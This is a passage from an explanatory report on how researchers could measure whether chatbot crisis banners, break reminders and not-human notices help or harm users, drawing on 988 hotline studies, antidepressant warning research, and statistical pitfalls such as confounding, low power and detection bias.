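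Until then, these trials offer some guidance about chatbot messages. Judging by the Sydney texts, a message might help even when people know that a machine sent it, though these patients also knew which hospital was behind it. A crisis banner has similar content to those texts, but it appears during a conversation rather than months after a crisis. A break reminder that returns every time the user ignores it is more like the skills course's reminders, although stopping for the night is a much smaller request than learning to manage painful emotions. None of these trials tested anything like a notice that the chatbot is not human.

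## Population studies of hotlines, warnings and chatbot use

Even the outreach trial, with almost 19,000 patients, recorded only 45 suicides. The United States records that many about every eight hours, so national data could reveal an effect on deaths that most trials are too small to detect. But nobody randomised the people in those data, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the change they are studying, and their results can depend heavily on how they make that estimate.

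### Projecting suicides without 988

Many chatbots refer American users to 988, the national crisis line. The number replaced a ten-digit one in July 2022, and more than $1.5 billion went into expanding its crisis centres. Contacts have since more than doubled. In April 2026, Vishal Patel of Harvard Medical School and two colleagues published a study in JAMA that compared suicides among people aged 15 to 34 with the number expected without 988.

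AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) describes the method. The researchers took the deaths recorded from January 1999 until the launch and fitted a model of their long-term trend, their seasonal pattern and the tendency of each period to resemble the one before. They ran the model forward to December 2024 as if nothing had changed in July 2022, then subtracted the projected deaths from the actual ones:

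35,529 − 39,901 = −4,372.

That is 11% fewer deaths than projected (95% confidence interval 8.7% to 13.1%). The interval is narrow because it is based on the assumption that the old pattern would have continued, and it leaves out the possibility that suicides would have started to fall in 2022 anyway.

Suicides in this age group actually fell, rather than only falling below a forecast. According to Harvard Gazette's *Simpler is better when it comes to saving lives* (2026), the rate rose from about 11 per 100,000 in 2010 to nearly 18 in 2022, then dropped to about 15. But other things changed at the same time, which makes the drop harder to attribute to any one cause. Jonathan Singer, a professor of social work, pointed out in Miami Herald's *Youth Suicides Declined After Creation of National Hotline* that the pandemic was ending and that schools, faith communities and social media were introducing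 prevention programmes.

Patel's team recalculated the projection without the pandemic years and still found fewer deaths than expected. This addresses the concern that those years distorted the trend, but it doesn't account for any relief people felt once the pandemic was over. The comparison with England is more useful for that, because the pandemic ended there too, but England did not change its crisis line, and suicides among young people did not fall in the same way. In the United States, suicides among people over 65, who use 988 less, were only 4.5% below projection. Cancer deaths, which a crisis line should not affect, did not change.

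The team also compared states. Young people's suicides were 18.2% below projection in the ten states where answered calls increased most (by 146%), and 10.6% below in the ten where calls increased least (by 24%). Patel and colleagues saw this as a sign that more use of 988 led to fewer deaths.

The same figures also give reason for doubt, because a straight line through the two groups implies that a state with no increase in calls would still have had about 9% fewer deaths than projected. Two points are weak evidence for a straight line, and the earliest extra calls may have prevented the most deaths. Unless they did, most of the 11% national drop below projected deaths has little to do with how many more people called, and either something else lowered suicides or the projection was too high.

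The remaining gap between states may have other causes. In Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*, Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, a mental health policy researcher at Syracuse University, says that states where use grew most may also be investing more in prevention generally. The size of the effect also depends on the age group. Patel told the Harvard Gazette that the effect looked slight when the team first examined all ages, and that they saw the larger fall when they broke the figures down by age. There was good reason to look at young adults, who had taken up 988 more than anyone else, but a result that researchers find by dividing up the data needs confirmation in new data.

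### Comparing states before and after

*The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health* (Hansen, Kannan and Zhang, 2026) used a different method, *difference-in-differences*. Before 988, some states answered nearly all the crisis calls routed to them, while others missed many. The new funding should have improved the service most in the states that had missed the most calls. If answering more calls in-state prevents suicide, deaths should have fallen most in those states.

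Suppose that a state with a large gap had 20 suicides per 100,000 people before 988 and 18 afterwards, while a state with a small gap went from 15 to 14. The difference-in-differences is

(18 − 20) − (14 − 15) = −1.

Only the extra fall of 1 counts as an effect of the bigger improvement in service. The subtraction removes the influence of lasting differences between the states, such as gun ownership or rural isolation, and of anything that affected both equally, such as the end of the pandemic. It requires the *parallel trends* assumption that the two states' rates would have changed by the same amount if their crisis lines had improved equally. Nobody can observe this directly, but similar trends before 2022 would make it more plausible.

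Hansen and colleagues found that states with larger gaps started answering more of their calls, but suicide mortality did not detectably fall there relative to other states. The estimates were precise enough to rule out even a modest fall in the short run. Mental health in the wider population did not clearly improve either.

This result does not show that 988 does not work, because the subtraction also cancels any benefit that every state shared. If having an easily remembered number saved lives equally everywhere, this method would show no effect.

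A call that a state does not answer may still be answered elsewhere. *Maui Wildfire and 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline Call Volume and Capacity* explains that 988 passes callers to a national overflow centre when the local wait is too long. Part of the improvement was therefore that callers reached a counsellor in their own state sooner. These counsellors are more likely to know the local services, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026), but reaching one sooner is a smaller improvement than getting help instead of none.

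### Whether the two studies conflict

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two teams estimated different effects. Patel's team estimated the combined effect of everything that changed in July 2022 on people aged 15 to 34. Hansen and colleagues estimated the effect of extra capacity in some states, and their main estimate covers overall suicide mortality. People aged 15 to 34 account for about 29% of American suicides, so 11% fewer deaths among them would lower the national total by a little over 3%. Any difference between states would probably be smaller still. Both teams could therefore be right if 988 helped young people across the country.

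Patel's comparison of states suggests that answering more calls reduced deaths, but Hansen and colleagues' results suggest otherwise. Hansen and colleagues have the stronger design because they sorted states by a gap that existed before the launch. Patel's team sorted them by how much calls grew afterwards, and an active state government could have raised calls while lowering suicides by other means. *Lives on the Line*, an honours thesis from Emory University, links higher 988 funding per person to fewer suicides, but it has the same problem because states choose their own funding.

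Whether 988 prevents deaths is still an open question. PolicyLab's *Meeting Adolescents’ Mental Health Needs Through 988 and Crisis Support* (2026) acknowledges that Patel's data do not show causality, but then states that "the question now is not whether 988 works". Callers often feel less suicidal by the end of a call, which is a good reason to keep the line open, but nobody has shown how many of them would otherwise have died.

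A chatbot's crisis banner might still matter for people who would never have thought of a crisis line. When Ueda-Ballmer surveyed adults under 50 about where they might turn for support, far more named generative AI than 988.

### Warnings on antidepressants

The other long-running dispute is about a safety message that may have backfired. In 2003, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began warning that antidepressants might increase suicidal thoughts and behaviour in young people. From 2005, it required a boxed warning on the label, and in 2007 it extended the warning to young adults. The evidence came from randomised trials in which no children died by suicide, but suicidal thinking or behaviour was about twice as common among children taking the drugs as among those taking a placebo.

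The FDA wanted doctors to watch these patients more closely. But critics believe that the warnings, though accurate, increased the danger they described, because they frightened doctors and families away from treatment and more young people harmed themselves as a result.

In *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014) tested this with an *interrupted time series*, the same general approach as Patel's. They looked for a break in the trend after the warnings, using the health records of more than seven million people from 2000 to 2010. Transforming Health (2014) reported that antidepressant use among adolescents fell by 31% and suicide attempts rose by almost 22%. Completed suicides did not change in any age group.

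Ten years later, Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*, reviewed 34 studies and kept the 11 whose designs they considered sound. According to The Hospitalist, doctor visits for depression fell by 20% to 40% and antidepressant use by 20% to 50%, and drug poisonings and suicides then increased. Only one of the 11 studies checked whether doctors monitored patients more closely, as the FDA intended, and it found no sign that they did.

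#### What counted as a suicide attempt

Lu and colleagues counted poisonings with psychiatric drugs as a *proxy outcome*, an easier-to-measure stand-in for suicide attempts. Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020), in *Duty to Warn*, object that two researchers from the study Lu and colleagues cited to justify this proxy wrote in to say it was a poor measure of attempts. Spielmans and colleagues also find it illogical that fewer prescriptions for these drugs would lead to more poisonings with them. This second objection is less persuasive, because an untreated teenager can take somebody else's tablets.

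Spielmans and colleagues also point out that antidepressant use changed by less than one percentage point. Soumerai, Penfold and colleagues reply in *Response to “Black Box Warning Did Not Cause Increased Suicides”* that fewer than 2% of adolescents were taking the drugs to begin with, so use fell by more than 30% in relative terms.

Both figures are correct, and the small one matters for judging the proposed cause. If a full 1% of adolescents went without medication because of the warnings, and they alone accounted for a 22% rise in poisonings among all adolescents, their own rate would have had to rise by 22 times the average adolescent's rate. This is possible, because depressed teenagers are at much higher risk than average, but it is a large effect to attribute to a missing prescription. Soumerai's group partly answers this by pointing out that therapy and diagnosis also declined, so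 the warnings could have affected many more young people than those who lost a drug.

#### When suicides rose

*In Defense of the Boxed Warning* (Cato Institute, 2026), by Marc Stone, Andrew Mosholder and Tarek Hammad, argues that the timing does not fit the claim that the warning raised youth suicides by reducing antidepressant prescribing. At least two of the three worked on the trial analyses behind the warning. Between early 2005 and the end of 2007, prescribing to young people fell by 20%, but the suicide rate also fell, by 30% among girls aged 15 to 19 and 13% among boys. Prescribing was back to its 2004 level by 2011, and girls' suicides began to rise steeply two or three years later.

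They also doubt that the warning caused the drop in prescribing. In 2005, prescriptions fell in every age group up to 54, although the warning then covered only children and adolescents. Several popular drugs were also losing their patents, and manufacturers cut promotional spending by about 35% between 2004 and 2006.

Arif Khan and colleagues, whose article *A Tragic Unintended Consequence* (2026) prompted this criticism, replied in *Barriers to Care Remain* (Cato Institute, 2026). They suggest that the fall in suicides up to 2007 may have continued an earlier decline, and that a label change takes time to reach patients because pharmacies keep selling old stock. Soumerai's group, however, had described the effects on treatment, suicidal behaviour and deaths as almost simultaneous, and an explanation that allows for both immediate and long-delayed harm is very hard to disprove.

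Part of the disagreement is about baselines. If a suicide rate was already falling, it can keep falling but more slowly, and so end up higher than projected. For this reason, Soumerai's group insists on comparing each rate with its earlier trend, and ranks studies that don't as weak. Stone and colleagues reply that researchers using these before-and-after methods can mistake existing trends and unrelated changes for the effect of a policy. Their criticism applies equally to the finding that suicides fell below projections after 988, which people might be less inclined to question because it was good news.

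Khan and colleagues admit that a direct causal link is hard to establish. They propose removing the boxed warning and seeing whether outcomes change, but that would be another before-and-after comparison, open to the same objections.

The evidence is fairly good that young people got less treatment for depression after the warnings, though the warnings may not be the only reason. The evidence on suicide attempts is weaker because they were measured by a proxy. It is weakest on deaths, where Lu and colleagues found no change and later studies disagree. The episode is still a reason to check whether people do what a chatbot message is meant to encourage, and whether they give up something that was helping them. A reminder that a chatbot is not human could drive a lonely user away from it without bringing them closer to a person. How much that matters depends on how much the chatbot was helping,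 which is also uncertain.

### People who chose to chat more

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran an experiment that included an observational study, and the two produced different results. They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

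The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. But people who chose to use the chatbot more, whatever their condition, ended the study lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable than lighter users, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels on these measures.

Long chats may make people lonely, but nobody assigned participants to long or short chats, so other explanations are possible. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may talk to the chatbot for longer and also become lonelier, and adjusting for loneliness at the start would not account for the break-up. This is *confounding*, in which a third factor, here the break-up, affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, so the two move together even if neither affects the other. Loneliness could also lead directly to more chatting.

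Random assignment allows a rough check on whether longer use does harm. People assigned the expressive voice used the chatbot for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for those assigned text, and their own circumstances do not explain the difference. The expressive-voice group did not fare detectably worse, as it should have if the extra minutes did serious harm. However, 1.8 minutes a day is a small difference, and the voice itself might have helped enough to hide some harm. The trial is even weaker evidence about people who talk to a companion chatbot for hours, since its heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day.

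Another version of the paper, dated March 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, did report differences between conditions. For example, people assigned to a voice were slightly less lonely than those assigned to text. But those estimates compared people who had spent equal time with the chatbot, and the condition itself affected how long people spent. Someone who talks for ten minutes a day by text may be more eager for company than someone who talks for as long with an engaging voice. Matching people on time can therefore reintroduce confounding that randomisation had removed.

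Loneliness also fell slightly on average over the four weeks. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether the drop was due to the chatbot or the season.

### How a helpful banner could look harmful

Confounding is much stronger for crisis messages, because the classifier is designed to send them to people who seem to be in danger. In a hypothetical population of a million users, 10,000 are in severe distress. Without a banner, 2% of the distressed users and 0.04% of the others would harm themselves in the next month. Seeing the banner would cut any user's risk by a quarter. The classifier shows it to 8,000 of the distressed users and, by mistake, to 10,000 of the others.

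| Users | Saw the banner | Harmed themselves | Did not see it | Harmed themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In severe distress | 8,000 | 120 (1.5%) | 2,000 | 40 (2%) |
| Not in severe distress | 10,000 | 3 (0.03%) | 980,000 | 392 (0.04%) |
| Everyone | 18,000 | 123 (0.68%) | 982,000 | 432 (0.04%) |

In each of the first two rows, people who saw the banner were less likely to harm themselves than people who did not. In the bottom row, they were more than 15 times as likely to do so. A journalist or a court that saw only the bottom row could conclude that the banner was dangerous, although it prevented about 41 people from harming themselves.

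A company can't correct for this by comparing equally distressed people, as the upper rows do, because it can't observe distress. It has only the users' words and a classifier's score. Among severely distressed users, those who trigger the classifier have probably written more alarming messages. Suppose their risk without a banner would be 3%, compared with 2% for those the classifier missed. A banner that cut the 3% risk by a quarter would lower it to 2.25%, but would still look harmful because that is higher than 2%.

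Adjusting for more information would reduce this error, but researchers couldn't be sure they had eliminated it. Difference-in-differences would help only if something other than users' risk, such as a new state law, changed who got the message.

Break reminders have a similar problem. A notice shown after three hours reaches only people who have been chatting for three hours. If the pattern in Fang and colleagues' trial extends to sessions that long, these users will be lonelier than average whether or not the notice has any effect.

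When people choose whether to receive a message, the error can be in the opposite direction. If those who switch on Claude's optional break reminders were already coping better than other users, the reminders could appear to improve sleep even if they had no effect.

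## Why the effect is hard to measure

Random assignment would remove this confounding, because chance would decide who got the message. But self-harm and suicide are rare, so a randomised trial may record too few cases to detect a real effect. Researchers can also measure the wrong outcome, lose contact with the participants whose outcomes matter most, or report an average that hides serious harm to some participants.

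### How many events a trial needs

*Statistical power* is the probability that a study will find a statistically significant difference if there is a real effect of a given size. *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses* (Jaksic, Perneger and Combescure, 2026) reports that most large clinical trials are designed to have 80% or 90% power. A difference is usually considered significant if one at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no effect. Because a message could help or harm, the test should be two-sided, which means it counts differences in both directions.

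When a trial compares how soon people in two groups harm themselves, its power depends on the number of events, and the number of people matters only because it determines how many events occur. Oncostat's *Sample Size computation methods for survival endpoints* gives the standard formula, which dates from 1983. For two equal groups, 80% power and a 5% two-sided test, it is

events = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln HR)² = 31.4 / (ln HR)².

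HR is the hazard ratio, and ln HR is its natural logarithm, which is the same distance from zero whether the rate doubles or halves. The typical random error in ln HR is about 2 divided by the square root of the number of events. An estimate must be at least 1.96 of these errors from zero to be statistically significant. For 80% of estimates to be significant, the true effect must be another 0.84 errors from zero, or 2.8 in total.

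A trial needs about 630 events across both groups to detect a message that raises the rate of self-harm by 25% (ln HR = 0.223), and about 3,460 to detect one that raises it by 10% (ln HR = 0.095). Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of events needed, because the formula divides by the square of ln HR. Detecting a 20% reduction would also take about 630 events, since a hazard ratio of 0.80 is the inverse of 1.25.

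The 4 in the formula applies only to groups of equal size. If a company withheld a message from 10% of users, it would need about 1,750 events to detect a 25% increase.

### From events to people

The United States has about 14 suicides per 100,000 people a year. A message that raised the rate by 25% would bring it to 17.5 in one group, for an average of 15.75 across the trial. To observe 630 deaths, researchers would have to follow

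630 / 0.0001575 = 4 million people for a year.

Self-harm is more common than suicide, especially among people already known to be at risk. In the outreach trial that offered online skills training, 3.10% of the usual care group harmed themselves over 18 months. The last column of the table uses that rate.

| Hazard ratio | Events needed | People followed for a year, counting suicides | High-risk patients followed for 18 months, counting self-harm |
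|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 3,460 | 23.5 million | 106,000 |
| 1.25 | 630 | 4 million | 18,000 |
| 1.50 | 190 | 1.1 million | 4,900 |
| 2.00 | 65 | 310,000 | 1,400 |

These figures assume that researchers can track every patient for the whole study. Simon and colleagues expected 2% of their patients to leave the health plan each month, after which the researchers could no longer see their hospital visits. With losses like those in that trial, the figure of 18,000 rises to about 21,000.

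Trials of therapy can be much smaller because researchers expect much larger effects. *Telehealth Brief Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Suicide Prevention* calculated that 82 people would be enough, assuming that 20% of one group and 40% of the other would attempt suicide. It also planned a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. Nobody has good reason to expect a pop-up to halve suicide attempts, and a one-sided test for benefit could not detect harm.

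The largest platforms have enough users even for the trial in the top row, since four million people is about a third of 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users. But a trial needs far more people if many of them never see the message. Suppose a banner raises suicide risk by 25% among those who see it, but they account for only one in ten of the deaths in the trial. The overall hazard ratio is then 1.025, and detecting it would take about 51,000 deaths among some 360 million people.

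Platforms don't know which users were harmed. A company may know little about a user beyond an email address. If the user dies, the company sees only that the messages have stopped, as they also do when someone switches to another chatbot. A user who survives a suicide attempt may return and never mention it.

Investigating the known deaths would not settle the question either. In most trials of mental health treatment, a suicide attempt leads to a review of whether the treatment played a part. Simon and colleagues decided against such reviews because they expected several hundred attempts and did not think that examining them individually could establish the cause. Instead, they planned to compare the groups' rates three times a year for signs of harm.

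### Why a significant result can exaggerate

In the outreach trial, the skills training and usual care groups had 368 cases of self-harm combined. The trial found a hazard ratio of 1.29. To have 80% power to detect an effect of that size, it would have needed about 480 cases, or about 590 at its stricter significance threshold. The planners had aimed for 90% power to detect a 25% reduction in self-harm, but by the power formula, 368 cases give about 70% power to detect that reduction.

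The increase was significant even though the trial was underpowered, but this does not show that the effect is strong. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* explains that random error is large in a small study, so the estimates that reach significance tend to be those that random error has pushed away from zero.

With 368 events and the trial's significance threshold, an estimated hazard ratio would be significant only if it were above about 1.26 or below about 0.79. If the true ratio were 1.10, the trial would fail to detect the harm about nine times in ten. When it did find significant harm, the estimated ratio would average about 1.33, a 33% increase in hazard when the true increase was 10%.

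Jaksic and colleagues measured this exaggeration by simulating large numbers of trials that compared two averages. Significant results overstated the true effect by an average of 13% at 80% power, 29% at 60% power, and 78% at 30% power. Below 30% power, fewer than one in 20 significant results in the right direction came within 25% of the true value.

Nobody can say exactly where the outreach trial falls on this scale, because its power depends on the unknown true effect. But its result was unexpected and only just significant, so if the skills course did increase self-harm, the true increase is probably smaller than 29%.

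Estimates of benefit can be exaggerated too. Stevens and colleagues planned their Sydney trial of text messages around earlier postcard trials, which together had found 34% fewer repeat visits to hospital. The texts were associated with 22% fewer. The researchers attribute the gap to differences in setting and to the use of texts instead of postcards, but the earlier estimates may also have been too high. Detecting a 22% reduction takes nearly three times as many events as detecting a 34% reduction.

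### Proxies that move differently from behaviour

Suicides are rare, so researchers can collect far more data by counting a more common outcome, such as suicidal thoughts. *Risk of suicidality in clinical trials of antidepressants in adults* (Stone, Laughren and colleagues, 2009) pooled 372 trials that drug companies had submitted to the FDA. Of the 99,231 participants, 378 reported suicidal thoughts without acting on them, 144 attempted suicide or prepared to, and eight died by suicide.

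Suicidal thoughts and behaviour did not clearly change together in placebo-controlled trials of antidepressants. Among people aged 25 to 64 with psychiatric disorders, the odds of having suicidal thoughts alone were 28% lower on an antidepressant than on a placebo (95% confidence interval 8% to 44% lower). The odds of suicidal behaviour were 3% higher (95% confidence interval 32% lower to 58% higher). The two intervals overlap, so the drugs may have reduced behaviour too. Still, measuring only thoughts would have shown a benefit that was not clear for behaviour.

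The "thoughts alone" category also leaves out anyone who went on to act, so a treatment that moved people from thinking about suicide to attempting it would lower the count. For this reason, Stone and colleagues did not treat the category as clinically important. A chatbot study could easily reproduce this defect.

A proxy can also get worse when people are becoming safer. *A lived experience co-designed study protocol for a randomised control trial* describes a trial of two therapies that will check whether reported suicidal thoughts rise as attempts fall. That pattern might mean that people have become more willing to seek help. Similarly, someone who finds a chatbot's response helpful the first time they disclose suicidal thoughts may mention suicide more often afterwards. A company that tracked only the number of such messages would count the increase as harm.

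Clicks on a helpline link are an even less direct measure of suicidal behaviour, as the ResourceBot study showed. To turn a rise in clicks into an estimate of lives saved, researchers would need to know how many clicks lead to a conversation and how many conversations prevent an attempt, but neither number is known for any chatbot.

### When a message changes what gets recorded

Hospital records are better evidence of behaviour, but they include only people who go to hospital, so they are open to the detection bias that the outreach trial's team looked for. Núñez and Matthews (2025), in *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, regard death from any cause as the only outcome entirely free of this bias. Self-reported symptoms are the most exposed to it.

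Studies of crisis referrals are especially prone to this bias because the referrals are meant to get people to seek help. In British studies, only about 12% of young people's self-harm led to an emergency department visit. At that rate, if a group of young users who see no message has 1,000 episodes of self-harm, hospitals would record 120 of them. Suppose a message prevents 100 episodes in an otherwise identical group and persuades more people to get treatment, so that 16% of the remaining 900 episodes lead to a hospital visit. Hospitals would then record 144 episodes. Self-harm would have fallen by 10%, but a researcher using hospital data would report a 20% increase.

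Counting hospital visits can also make a message look more protective than it is. If the message makes people afraid that a hospital will call the police or their parents, fewer of them will go.

Something like the first pattern may have occurred in a Copenhagen trial described in National Elf Service's *assertive outreach no better than standard care at preventing further suicide attempts*. The trial randomised 243 people who had recently attempted suicide. Nurses visited half of them at home over six months and sometimes went with them to appointments. According to hospital records, 16% of the people with a nurse attempted suicide again within a year, compared with 11% of the others. When the researchers asked the patients, 12% of those with a nurse reported an attempt, compared with 18% of the others.

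Neither difference was significant, so both could be due to chance. But the researchers suggested detection bias as an explanation, which is plausible because a nurse who learns of an attempt is likely to make sure the patient gets treatment. *The effect of the SAFE intervention on post-discharge suicidal behavior* raises the same possibility about a Danish programme that taught patients to plan for a crisis.

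Asking people directly about self-harm captures episodes that never reached a hospital, but it also changes which kinds of episodes the study counts. In *Effect of Systematic Follow-Up by General Practitioners after Deliberate Self-Poisoning*, patients' reports disagreed with medical records, probably because patients included less serious episodes for which they had not sought care.

### Losing the people who leave

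Surveys, including the Koko trial's, also miss people who do not answer. In the Copenhagen trial, about 77% of the patients with a nurse reported whether they had later attempted suicide, compared with 62% of those without one. If patients who were doing badly were less likely to reply, the survey missed more of them in the group without a nurse.

A chatbot company studying these messages is likely to lose some participants because an unwelcome message can itself make people leave. In a hypothetical study, two groups each contain 1,000 distressed users, 100 of whom will harm themselves within a month whether or not they receive the message. A month later, the company surveys everyone who still uses the chatbot. In the group without the message, a fifth of those who harmed themselves and a fifth of everyone else have left, so 80 of the remaining 800 report self-harm, or 10%. In the group with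 the message, half of those who harmed themselves and a fifth of everyone else have left, so 50 of the remaining 770 report self-harm, or 6.5%. The message therefore appears to have cut self-harm by about a third, even though it had no effect.

A helpful message could look harmful if it changes who keeps using the chatbot. For example, break reminders may lead people who are recovering to spend their evenings with friends and stop using the chatbot. The remaining users would then be in worse condition, on average, than the original group.

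In the outreach trial, Simon and colleagues avoided this error by searching hospital and death records for everyone they had randomised, including people who ignored every invitation. They had warned in their plan that an analysis of participants alone "would certainly be biased". Such an analysis would also have included few long-term users, since only 2% stayed engaged with the skills training for more than nine months, according to The Mental Elf. A company that judged a programme like this by its long-term users would be studying only the few people who liked it enough to stay.

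### Harm hidden in an average

Even a trial that is large enough, measures the right outcome and loses no participants can miss serious harm to a minority. In a hypothetical trial, 100,000 distressed users get a crisis message and another 100,000 get nothing. In each group, 90,000 people have someone they could turn to and 10,000 do not. The message helps people who have support to call a friend, but it makes those without support feel rejected.

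| Users | Number in each group | Harmed themselves without the message | Harmed themselves with the message | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have someone to turn to | 90,000 | 360 | 288 | 0.80 |
| Have nobody | 10,000 | 200 | 260 | 1.30 |
| Everyone | 100,000 | 560 | 548 | 0.98 |

The overall ratio of 0.98 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.10, so the company would report no significant difference. Yet the message has prevented 72 people from harming themselves and led 60 others to do so. There are enough events to detect both effects with about 80% power, but only if the researchers know which users are isolated. If they never asked about isolation, adding users would only give them a more precise estimate of the misleading average.

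In the antidepressant trials, the average effect hid differences between age groups. Across all adults, the drugs had no clear effect on suicidal behaviour, with an odds ratio of 1.12 (0.79 to 1.58). Among people under 25 with psychiatric disorders, 32 of 4,780 on an antidepressant and 8 of 2,621 on a placebo showed suicidal behaviour, an odds ratio of 2.30 (1.04 to 5.09). Among those aged 65 or over, the figures were 1 of 3,907 and 7 of 2,397, which suggests that the drugs were strongly protective. Only 8% of participants were under 25, so they had little influence on the average.

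Stone and colleagues point out that the overall result would probably have looked worse if the participants had been younger. The average effect measured on a general-purpose chatbot might likewise be a poor guide to the effect on a companion app with more teenage or lonely users, even if both apps sent the same message.

Researchers who search for a vulnerable subgroup will often find one by chance. If a message has no effect on anyone and a team tests 20 unrelated subgroups, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant difference. The result for young adults is more credible than a chance finding from such a search, because earlier trials had found a similar risk in children and the team had decided in advance to look at the youngest adults. The effect also changed steadily with age. But the estimate for young adults is based on 40 people and only just reached significance,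 so the true odds ratio may well be lower than 2.30.

### What "no significant difference" means

A non-significant result means that the data are reasonably compatible with no effect, but they may be just as compatible with a large one. The antidepressant trials recorded only eight suicides, and the odds ratio for suicide was 2.13, with a confidence interval from 0.41 to 10.99. The drugs made no significant difference to suicide, but the data could not exclude either a 59% reduction in the odds or an elevenfold increase. Stone and colleagues therefore said that their study could do little to settle whether antidepressants affect deaths. Jaksic and colleagues warn that safety analyses are often underpowered in this way because harms are uncommon and researchers usually choose a trial's size to detect a benefit.

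A trial can show that a message is reasonably safe only if its confidence interval excludes any increase in risk large enough to matter. This takes as much data as detecting the smallest such increase. If a message had no effect, a trial would need about 3,460 events to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 10% increase in risk.

Suppose a company tests a banner on 20,000 distressed users, half of whom see it, and 200 people in each group harm themselves. The hazard ratio is 1.00, but the confidence interval runs from 0.82 to 1.22. If the company then showed the banner to a million similar users, the trial data would be compatible with anything from about 3,600 fewer people harming themselves to about 4,300 more.

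## Study designs that could answer the question

No single study is likely to solve all of these problems. Designs that can count deaths usually give researchers little control over who gets the message, while those with good control usually have to measure a milder outcome, such as loneliness. Because the designs have different weaknesses, similar results from two or three of them would be more convincing than a result from a larger version of any one.

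### Randomising the wording or timing

In the simplest experiment, a company randomly assigns each account to one version of a message and keeps it on that version for months. One group might see a reminder after one hour that the chatbot is not human, and the other group might see it after three. Both groups keep the same crisis help, so random assignment doesn't affect whether a suicidal person gets a helpline number. To test a crisis referral, the company could compare its usual banner with a button that connects the user straight to a counsellor.

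This design suits any message that the company controls and any outcome that researchers can measure equally well in both groups, from loneliness to hospital treatment for self-harm. It works best if researchers start tracking each user when that user's first message is due. In a group that gets no message, the software would record when one would have appeared. Starting then excludes the millions of users who would never have seen the message and would dilute the result. Koko's 2017 trial did something similar by randomising everyone at sign-up and analysing only the people its classifier later flagged. This approach works only for the first message, because that message may affect who is still chatting when the second is due.

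Claude's break reminders are optional, so a company can't randomly assign people to use them, but it could randomise who gets an invitation to switch them on. If 10% of invited users and 2% of uninvited users switched them on, any difference between the groups would come from the extra 8% of invited users. The trial would then need about 150 times as many people as one that could assign the reminders directly.

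The main weakness of comparing two wordings is that the trial would find no difference if both raised the risk by the same amount. Trials of break reminders and of reminders that the chatbot is not human should therefore include a group that gets no message, wherever the law allows it. Self-harm is also so rare that only a large company could run such a trial with it as the outcome.

Researchers can run experiments on milder outcomes without a company's help. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The others carried on as usual. The study had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. Those asked to chat became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives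 and more depressed than the others, and they ate dinner alone more often. They still rated the conversations as pleasant, which is a good reason not to judge a wellbeing message by whether users like it.

Three economists recruited people through a survey company's online panel, according to their analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026). Participants consented online, and nobody collected their chats. After a pilot with 1,000 people, the team chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations even if a fifth of participants dropped out. Other researchers could test reminders similarly by asking panel members to install a browser extension like the one Elangovan's team built. The extension would show reminders to a random half of them, but it would miss conversations in phone apps.

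Fréget and colleagues randomised chatbot use rather than messages, and they did not plan to measure suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The trial was also too small and too short to show much about suicide attempts. About 0.6% of American adults attempt suicide in a year, and at that rate about six of the 12,365 participants would have done so during the 28 days.

### Randomising every occasion

In a *micro-randomised trial*, the software decides at random whether to show a message each time one could appear. The same person might get a break reminder on Monday night and none on Wednesday. Two hours after each occasion, the app prompts them to rate their distress, and researchers compare the ratings after a reminder with those after no reminder.

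The trial can be small because each person provides many comparisons. With 200 people and 15 occasions each, it would have 80% power to detect a change of about 0.1 standard deviations in a person's own ratings. An ordinary trial that randomised and surveyed the same 200 people once could detect only a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations or more between the groups. The 0.1 figure assumes that everyone answers and that a reminder does not affect the rating after next.

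This design suits break reminders, comments on mood and check-ins, whose effects may last only hours. The German patients who said that survey questions had triggered suicidal thoughts also said that the reaction soon passed. A rating two hours after a message might catch such a reaction, which a survey at the end of a month would miss. Researchers could also test whether a reminder does more harm when it arrives just after someone has confided in the chatbot.

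Two recent suicide studies came close to using the design. ResourceBot, tested in 2024, appeared whenever a participant reported suicidal intent above a set threshold. If the app had randomly shown either ResourceBot or a plain list of services each time, the team could have measured what the extra questions added. With only 221 occasions, though, they could have detected only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or larger. Knorr and Ammerman's 2025 study compared moods after completed and missed phone calls, but participants decided whether to take the calls. Randomising calls when risk was moderate, while still calling everyone in serious danger, would have removed that problem.

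The main weakness is that the outcome is short-term. A person can feel calmer two hours after a message and still be more likely to harm themselves a month later, perhaps because they have learned not to mention suicide. Missing ratings are also a problem if people who feel worse after a message ignore the question that follows. The effect may wear off, too. In HeartSteps, an early micro-randomised trial of prompts to go for a walk, the prompts increased walking at first but lost most of their effect within weeks.

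### Comparing a person with themselves

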